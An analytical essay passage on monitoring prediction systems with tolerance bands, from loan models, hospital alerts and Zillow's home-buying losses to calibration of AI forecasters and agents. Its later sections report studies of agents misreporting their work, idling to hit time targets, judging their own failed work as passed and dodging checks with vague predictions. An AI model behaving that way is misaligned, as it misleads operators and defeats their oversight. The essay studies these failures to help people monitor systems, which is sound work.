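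They tested the rule on 1.35 million American loans, using a model that predicts default. The model started with loans from before 2010 and then went through nine yearly checks. Recalibrating carries a penalty of 1 unit and retraining a penalty of 5. The fourth column adds the absolute year-to-year changes in AUROC and ECE, then averages them.

| Policy | Average AUROC | Average ECE | Average yearly change | Total cost |
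|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| DTRC | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

DTRC retrained once and recalibrated twice. Those updates should cost 7, so the 12 presumably includes the model's first training. DTRC achieved more than half of yearly retraining's improvement in ranking at about a quarter of the cost. But its calibration was worse than under either yearly schedule, and only slightly better than with no updates.

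Rahman and Tabassum prefer DTRC because its performance was the steadiest. Steadiness is a doubtful goal, because a model that guessed at random every year would have a perfectly steady AUROC of 0.5. The advantage is also small. With only nine years of data, the uncertainty ranges for DTRC (0.026 to 0.069) and yearly retraining (0.028 to 0.066) are almost the same. They also picked the drift limits after trying 23 sequences of updates on those same nine years, so a lender that had to choose its limits in 2010 would probably have done worse.

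The design has a more basic problem. Rahman and Tabassum say the rule acts only when drift coincides with measured failure, but under severe drift it retrains even if the model is still accurate, and under low drift it does nothing even if the model is failing. At the hospital, the rule would not respond to the cut in home care, because the inputs didn't change. Measured failure alone should be enough to start a review, and drift is more useful afterwards, as a clue to the cause.

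Yearly recalibration improved average calibration but made it less stable. Rahman and Tabassum attribute the instability to overreaction to noise in small yearly samples. A time lag seems at least as likely, because the data include over a million loans and each correction was fitted to the previous year's borrowers.

### Reviewers' time and authority

Someone has to do this diagnostic work, usually alongside another job. Four data scientists at the Mayo Clinic took monthly turns watching one model, Control Tower. They checked it every Monday and Thursday, and each check took 5 to 10 minutes if nothing was wrong. At that rate, a hospital with 50 models would need 8 to 17 hours a week, not including time spent investigating problems.

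The team's screen could easily have created more work than that. It showed 126 inputs, each in green unless a test at the 5% level found that it had drifted, which turned it red. About six would be red by chance even if nothing had changed, so the team didn't treat red as an order to act. Whoever was on duty emailed the others about any shift, and they discussed what to do. Faust and colleagues admit that this is subjective, since one person may dismiss a 5% shift that another wants to fix at once. They considered fixed limits but thought it impractical to define one for each of so many inputs.

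The team never collected outcomes, so it could not set a single limit on their total number, which would have been much simpler. It had planned to record which patients received palliative care, but other work took priority, so it monitored the model's predictions instead. The average predicted probability rose by 0.005% a day over two years, which Faust and colleagues call functionally small. If they mean percentage points, the rise adds up to about 3.7 points. Nobody could tell whether the average rose because patients had become sicker or because the model had drifted.

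Few hospitals have published even this much. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, searched the literature up to late 2023 and found 39 sources that described a specific monitoring method. Only nine reported using or testing it in a clinic, and a third were opinion papers or narrative reviews. The single official guideline contained little advice on which measures or statistics to use. With so few accounts, it's hard to know how often institutions loosen a limit after a breach. The question barely applies to the Mayo Clinic, where the team had no fixed limit for action.

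The Mayo team sent colour-coded notices to the doctors and nurses who used the scores. Blue meant that the tool was working normally, and green that its layout had changed. Yellow meant that scores might be out of date and that staff could decide whether to use them. Red meant that staff should not use the tool until the team had fixed a problem, such as an input that was missing altogether.

The authority to act on an alarm matters more than the choice of statistic, because an accurate diagnosis doesn't help if the person who makes it can only write a report. A pause is easy to reverse and usually urgent, so the analyst or senior nurse on duty should be able to order one when staff can manage without the scores. Retraining, permanent withdrawal and a return to use can wait for the independent panel. A pause doesn't repair the fault, though, and repairs depend on staffing. When the Mayo Clinic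 put IT staff on leave during the pandemic, faults that had taken a day to repair took up to a week.

### Zillow's home-buying programme

The American property website Zillow bought and resold homes through a programme called Zillow Offers. It needed to predict what each home would sell for three to six months later. If the prediction was too high, the company overpaid.

Zillow had a public tolerance band. It aimed to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even on the homes it sold, as it explained on an earnings call in November 2021 (Zillow Group, 2021). It made 5.76% in the second quarter of that year and expected to lose between 5% and 7% in the fourth. Chief executive Rich Barton said the company could have blamed extraordinary events, adjusted its models and carried on, but he thought it would be naive to expect no more such events.

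The board decided to close the programme on 2 November, according to Wolf Street (2021), a financial blog. In its announcement, Zillow Group (2021) reported a loss of about $304 million on the value of homes it had overpaid for and said it would cut a quarter of its workforce. Fortune (2021) reported that the company still had 9,800 houses to sell and contracts to buy 8,200 more. Two weeks before the decision, the company had stopped making new purchases and blamed a shortage of workers and builders, without mentioning its forecasts.

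Zillow's first large breach of the band was a second-quarter profit of 5.76%, almost three times as far from breaking even as the band allowed. It meant that prices or costs had differed from what the company expected. Zillow kept buying homes, and the $304 million loss came from those it bought in the third quarter. A review in July might not have predicted the turn in the market, but it would have come before most of those purchases. Breaching the band apparently had no fixed consequence, and few companies would stop to investigate an unexpected profit.

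Recalibration wouldn't have solved the problem either. The result swung the other way by 11 to 13 percentage points in two quarters. If Zillow had responded to the second quarter by raising its price forecasts, it would have paid even more for homes just before it began to lose money on them. When errors are large and keep changing sign, no constant correction removes them. The operator can only predict less far ahead, risk less on each prediction, or stop.

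Zillow's tolerance for error also depended on its plans. Barton said the business could be consistently profitable only at a large scale, where errors of this size would put too much capital at risk. He added that only about a tenth of the serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to Zillow. The forecasts were the main reason for closing the programme, but it might have survived the same errors if more sellers had accepted its offers.

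### The University of Michigan's sepsis alert

The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 on their chance of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within six hours. The University of Michigan's hospital sent an alert at a score of 6 or more, according to Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had complained that there were too many alerts. The hospital's clinical AI committee was responsible for the decision, and its chair, Karandeep Singh, co-authored both papers on the case.

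Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other hospital groups. They compared the third week before each group's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. Daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, although the number of patients fell by 35% as hospitals cancelled planned operations. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

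The two papers explain the rise differently. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious and say that the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues didn't test whether the alerts were right, but they point out that the remaining patients were sicker, so more of them may have needed attention. The committee didn't have to settle this before acting, because nurses who can't respond to every alert gain little from more of them, even accurate ones.

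Neither paper mentions the hospital setting a limit on the number of alerts beforehand, but the weekly figures from Wong and colleagues can be used to test one. In the eight weeks before the first cases, the 24 hospitals together averaged about 920 alerts a day, and a limit three standard deviations above that would have been 1,047. The total passed this limit only in the fourth week of the pandemic, about when Michigan's nurses had already forced a decision. For the share of patients with an alert, the limit would have been 10.3%, and the share reached 10.6% in the second week. The total took longer to pass its limit because the number of patients was falling. Eight weeks is a short history for setting limits, and Michigan's own figures may have differed, but charting the share might have given the committee two more weeks to prepare.

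Charting alerts would still not have revealed an older weakness in the model. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* describes a test on patients admitted to the same hospital in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63, much lower than its developer had reported. At a threshold of 6, it caught only 7% of the sepsis patients whom doctors had missed. Alert volume had been steady before the pandemic, so nurses had no sudden change to report, and only comparing the alerts with patient outcomes could have shown how little they added.

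### Returning a system to use

A system whose error has come back inside its band may still be unfit for use, because even a bad system can pass when there are few patients. Before a withdrawn system is used again, the operator should have to show that its error is small. The Basel rules likewise set a stricter standard for regaining approval to use a model than for keeping it.

The evidence the operator has to provide depends on the cause of the alarm. After a data fault, it may be enough to correct the records, rerun the system on them and check that the predictions match those from before the fault, which can take a day. If the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, the evidence must come from new outcomes, because the old ones prompted the repair.

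Suppose the hospital withdraws its system and recalibrates it from 10% to 13%. Finlayson and colleagues recommend running a model silently, with its output hidden from staff, before using it in a new setting. The same precaution makes sense before the hospital puts its recalibrated system back into use. The silent run also gives the hospital clean data, which it would otherwise need a holdout to collect.

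The hospital could require the 95% confidence interval for the true readmission rate to lie within 2 percentage points of the stated 13%. One month of 500 patients can't meet this condition, because the interval extends almost 3 points on either side of the observed rate. Over four months, the number of readmissions would have to fall between about 250 and 270 out of 2,000 patients, and even a perfectly repaired system would meet the condition only half the time. Over eight months, it would meet the condition more than nine times out of ten.

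Eight months is a long time for nurses to work without the score. If they have no other good way of choosing whom to call, the panel could bring the system back after four months on weaker evidence and check it more often at first. The panel should also look at the main patient groups separately and ask whether staff have time to act on the scores. Someone other than the person who made the repair should approve it.

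A sepsis alert could pass part of its test much sooner, because the number of alerts is known every day. Michigan could have run the model silently until the share of patients with an alert fell back towards 9%, while checking whether its alerts for recent patients were right. A few calm months would prove very little about a programme like Zillow's. It would have to be tested on past shocks to the housing market, to check that its forecasts would have stayed within the band using only the data available at the time.

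## Language models and agents that state their own confidence

The hospital's system makes one kind of prediction, 500 times a month, about similar patients. A general language model might estimate the odds of an interest rate cut and then, acting as an agent, give an 80% chance that its own software repair works. Engineers and regulators designed tolerance bands for systems with one narrow job, and it isn't clear that the bands also work for general models. American bank regulators left the question open when they excluded generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2.

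### Forecasts of world events

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The comparison extrapolates from human forecasts that the institute last collected in 2024. Systems that forecast this accurately can still be badly calibrated.

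*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight recent models on 287 yes-or-no questions about topics such as central bank decisions and drug approvals. The models could search only pages from before 1 July 2026, and the answers became known only after that date. GPT-6 Astra had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.058 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.110, although their Brier scores were close, at about 0.17 and 0.18.

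Chance could explain all of GPT-6 Astra's error, since a perfectly calibrated model that spread 287 forecasts evenly over ten groups would average an ECE of about 0.06. Claude Opus 5.5's ECE is probably too high to be due to chance alone. On 1,367 events, where chance matters less, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found an ECE of 0.05 or less for strong models and 0.06 to 0.2 for weaker ones.

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, reported much worse results on 300 questions from Kalshi, a US market for bets on future events. The ECE ran from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's ECE is probably so high partly because the prompt asked for a yes or no and then the probability of "yes", and the model often gave its confidence in its answer instead. It gave a number below 50% only once, so if its answers had matched its numbers, it would have answered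 "yes" almost every time and been right on about 40% of questions. It was right on 65%, so it must often have answered "no" with a number above 50%. If the numbers are read as confidence in its answers, its average of 80% was 15 points too high instead of 40. Anyone who sets a band on a language model's probabilities should first check which outcome they refer to.

Nel found overconfidence in all five models, but models have been underconfident on other subjects. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) asked models whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. Their average forecasts ranged from 65.8% to 71.4%, while 75.4% of the trials were completed. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four models forecast all 104 matches, and the models' favourites won more often than the models had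 predicted. This is weaker evidence because favourites in general did slightly better than the betting odds implied. All four models also backed the same outcome in 92% of matches, so their combined results provide little more evidence than one model's would.

### What agents claim about their own work

When agents estimate their own success, they mostly err toward overconfidence, and the error can be very large. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran three models on 100 difficult software tasks, then had another copy of each model review the finished code and estimate the chance that it worked.

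| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, but both models were still far too overconfident.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was also overconfident when estimating its chance of success before attempting a task. The test used 1,140 short programming tasks. In a second experiment, models could accept or decline jobs that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. The models chose almost rationally given their own estimates, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many jobs that they then failed.

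*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested newer models on two sets of command-line tasks, 189 in all. GLM-5.2 overstated its chances of success by 13 points on one set and 15 on the other. Two much smaller models overstated theirs by 22 to 41 points.

The best data on the most recent agents come from *AgentTime*, in which Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them and then timed separate runs. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 2.6 for Claude Fable 5.1, 2.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 3.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most forecasts were too high, whereas people tend to underestimate how long their own work will take. Sol's forecasts were about three times too high on average, so dividing them all by three would remove much of its error. The other two agents' forecasts were only 1.3 to 1.4 times too high on average, and most of their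 error was scatter, which no constant correction can remove.

Agents make many claims without stating a probability, and a tolerance band on stated probabilities can't catch those claims when they are false. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents that had to review a set of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agents didn't touch every file, even though bringing up a single line of a file counted as touching it. The paper found that the agents' reports of their work were commonly misleading.

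### How many outcomes a band needs

Suppose an agent claims an 80% chance of success on every task and succeeds on 70%. If the claim were right, the success rate over $n$ tasks would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/n} = 0.4/\sqrt{n}$. The 10-point gap equals three standard deviations when

$$0.10 = \frac{3 \times 0.4}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad n = 144$$

The number depends heavily on the size of the gap:

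| Claimed success | Actual success | Tasks until the gap equals three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 36 |
| 80% | 70% | 144 |
| 80% | 75% | 576 |
| 99% | 98% | 891 |

Even with 144 tasks, a limit at three standard deviations has only an even chance of catching the 70% agent, because the agent's observed success rate is as likely to fall above the limit as below it. Raising that chance to 90% takes about 320 tasks. Betting against the agent's claims, as in the section on continuous checking, would take a little over 100 tasks on average with a 5% lifetime limit on the chance of a false alarm, partly because this allows more false alarms than the three-standard-deviation limit.

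The overconfidence in the coding studies would be detectable much sooner. GPT-5.2 Codex's gap of 38 points reaches three standard deviations after about 12 tasks, and GLM-5.2's gap of 13 points does so after about 65. Sample size becomes a serious obstacle as agents improve. If an agent fails 2% of the time, twice the rate it claims, its operator needs nearly 900 outcomes to detect the difference.

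### Mixed tasks

Those 144 tasks also have to be comparable. Suppose an agent states 80% confidence on every task but succeeds on 90% of small repairs and 70% of large ones. With equal numbers of each, its overall success rate is 80%, so the tolerance band doesn't reveal the overconfidence on large repairs. If users then send mostly large repairs, the overall rate falls and triggers a review, although the agent hasn't changed.

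The operator could judge each type of task separately. But if 144 tasks are split evenly among six types, each type has only 24, and the success rate for a type would have to fall about 24 points below the claimed rate before the gap reached three standard deviations. Pooling tasks by type also assumes that the claims are about equally wrong on every task of that type, and that the tasks fail independently. Twenty repairs to the same program may all fail because of one missing password, in which case they provide little more evidence than one repair.

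Broad labels may not be enough for grouping tasks. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked six older models 3,000 questions from the betting market Polymarket, without letting them search. For each model, the Brier score varied several times more between subjects than between versions of Claude. The models also differed in which subjects they did best on, so an operator can't use one model's record to decide how to group tasks for another.

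### Changes of model

At ten checked tasks a week, an operator needs more than three months to collect 144 outcomes, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then. If so, the operator can start again or carry over some of the old evidence.

Suppose the old version succeeded on 101 of 144 tasks and the new one has succeeded on 18 of 20. The new results alone suggest a success rate of 90%. If each old task counts as much as a new one, the estimate is 73%, and if it counts a quarter as much, the estimate is 77%. Giving the old tasks full weight means assuming that the upgrade changed nothing, and ignoring them means assuming that the old results are irrelevant to the new version.

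Neither assumption fits the evidence well. Barkan and colleagues found that overconfidence fell steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models, but found no such trend among GPT or Llama models. In the Polymarket test, geopolitics was Claude Opus 4.1's best subject, with a Brier score of 0.102, and Claude Opus 4.6's worst, with 0.229. The test had only 34 geopolitics questions, so chance may explain part of the reversal. Overall, Opus 4.6 was slightly but significantly less accurate than its predecessor.

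Changing an agent's tools can affect its forecasts as much as changing its model. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded what four search services returned for 150 open questions and later had models forecast from those records. Switching the search service changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the gap between the best and worst models. A track record therefore applies to the whole system, including its search service, and an operator who changes the service should discount the old results as if the model had changed.

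The best way to choose the discount is to run both versions on the same tasks before the switch. This is easy for coding tasks with automatic tests, and Wang and colleagues' method can produce new forecasting questions for any past date that their archive covers. This approach still assumes that the test tasks resemble the operator's own.

### Outcomes judged by another model

Hospital records show whether a patient was readmitted, but for much of what agents do, such as summarising a contract, someone has to judge whether the agent succeeded. Companies often leave that judgement to another language model.

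Suppose an agent really succeeds on 70% of tasks, and the judge passes 95% of its successes but also 40% of its failures. The recorded success rate is $0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 78.5\%$. The agent's claim of 80% therefore looks about right, and more data from the same judge won't reveal the problem.

Some judges are this lenient. On one task in Suvarna and colleagues' study, the small model Qwen3.5-9B passed 31 of its own 32 attempts, though only one had worked. In the World Cup study, the models reviewed their own forecasts after learning the score. Gemini called 86% of its wrong picks incorrect, while ChatGPT did so for only 36% of its own. A judge from another company isn't always stricter. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 Codex favoured its own code, but Gemini gave higher estimates to GPT's code than to its own.

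If people check a sample of the judge's verdicts, the operator can correct for its leniency. With $a$ as the share of successes the judge passes, $b$ as the share of failures it passes and $r$ as the recorded rate, the true rate is

$$\frac{r-b}{a-b} = \frac{0.785-0.40}{0.95-0.40} = 0.70$$

But $b$ is hard to estimate. If people found 30 failures and the judge had passed 12 of them, the estimate of $b$ would be 40% with a standard deviation of 9 points. The agent's success rate would be 75% if the true value of $b$ were 30%, and 63% if it were 50%. That uncertainty is as large as the gap the operator is trying to detect.

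Automatic tests avoid a judge's grading errors, which is why *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) studied agent confidence only on programming tasks. An operator can set a narrow tolerance band where such tests exist. For other tasks, the band has to allow for the judge's errors as well as chance.

### Vague predictions

A system can also stay inside its band by making uninformative predictions. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of completing each of 50 tasks and a 10% chance of completing each of another 50. One forecaster predicts 90% or 10% as appropriate, and another predicts 50% for every task. Both are perfectly calibrated, so both fall within any band on calibration.

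| | States 90% or 10% | States 50% every time |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Failures found by checking the 50 least promising tasks | 45 of 50 | about 25 of 50 |

The Brier score separates them because it is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it considers correct. If that probability is $q$ and the forecaster states $p$, the expected score is

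$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The last term is the penalty for stating anything other than $q$. A forecaster who believes 90% but says 50% expects a score of 0.25 instead of 0.09.

Li and colleagues use a standard formula that splits the score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the squared calibration error. Resolution measures how much outcome rates differ between groups of cases with different forecasts, and uncertainty depends only on how common the event is. The informative forecaster scores $0 - 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.09$ and the vague one $0 - 0 + 0.25 = 0.25$. An operator could set an upper limit on reliability and a lower limit on resolution.

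Another option is to require sharpness, meaning that the forecasts must be specific. For example, the operator could require at least half of them to lie below 20% or above 80%. On its own, that rule rewards extreme forecasts whether or not they are right, so sharpness is valuable only in forecasts that are also calibrated. In the cancer study, DeepSeek answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of trials. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 it would have got by stating the overall completion rate every time. When the researchers repeated the forecasts six times on 150 trials, about a fifth of the trials got both a 0% and a 100%.

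Recalibration can correct a model's overconfidence without making it better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates, its ECE fell to 0.01, which would satisfy almost any tolerance band. But its AUROC was still 0.58, so the estimates were hardly better than guessing at identifying working code and would have given an engineer almost no help in deciding which repairs to check.

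Systems can also avoid commitment by declining to answer, as GPT-6 Astra did with some of Wang and colleagues' political questions, or by using words instead of numbers. *ResearchGym* (2026) quotes an agent that was trying to improve a machine-learning method and predicted that "Returns should improve substantially". The run's average return ended at about 17, against 3,395 for the original method. Most people would call that a failed prediction, but it can't be counted on a chart because the agent never said how much improvement it expected or by when. Anyone setting a band for agents should therefore specify the form of the prediction, require one for every task and count refusals.

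### Automatic fallback

For systems that act quickly, human review may come too late. Control engineers often pair a complex controller with a simple, trusted one that takes over when something goes wrong. A failed prediction could trigger the same switch in an AI system.

Through its related Safeguarded AI programme, the British research funder ARIA wants to combine scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that reduces the risks of other AI agents. It aims for quantitative safety guarantees like those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation. In the second version of its programme thesis, ARIA describes an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents would use to produce formally verified work. A proof about the real world holds only if the model of the world behind it is accurate. A failed prediction would be evidence that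 the model is wrong, so it would make sense to stop relying on the proof and switch to the fallback.

If the proof rules an event out, a single occurrence is enough to justify a switch. If the model only makes the event unlikely, someone has to set a limit, which is difficult when checks are frequent. With one independent check per second, limits at three standard deviations would cause a false switch about every six minutes. Allowing only one a year would require limits at about 5.5 standard deviations, and few operators know how often their system makes errors that far from the average.

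The fallback also has to be safe. Nurses can manage for a while without a readmission score, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records may do more damage than one that finishes with a small error. The operator would have to design a safe stopping point for each stage of the task and test it before relying on the switch.

### Whether the existing methods are enough

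There is a good case that agents need no new statistics, because a CUSUM or a betting method requires only a stated probability and an outcome, whether the probability came from a regression or a language model. Outcomes can also arrive much faster for agents than in lending or medicine. Suvarna and colleagues ran each of their 189 tasks 32 times per model, producing about 6,000 outcomes per model, although repeated attempts at one task provide little information about other tasks.

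Developers can also train agents to state better probabilities. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded small models for confidence that matched their results in text-based games. The agents learned to recognise earlier which tasks they would fail, but not to tell which of several attempts at the same task would fail. An operator needs that second ability when deciding whether to accept a particular piece of work.

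The argument against this is that an agent has no fixed population of tasks. Users choose the tasks, and once an agent has done well on easy work, they will probably give it harder work, which its record doesn't cover. Corrections to its stated confidence might not transfer between kinds of task either. Lowering every estimate would help with code, but it would make the cancer-trial forecasts worse, because those were already too low.

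An agent can also make its own predictions come true. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents how long to work, GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs. But in 14 of the 158 runs whose records they could classify, it appeared to finish early and then idled. An agent required to keep its time estimates inside a band could do the same, which would make its record look excellent but keep users waiting unnecessarily.

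A company with a steady queue of similar repairs and automatic tests can still use a CUSUM now. For a general assistant, nobody can be very sure which past tasks the next one resembles, so a good average on past tasks is weak grounds for accepting important work unchecked. Its operator would do better to have people check a random sample of all its work, and every task where a mistake would be serious.
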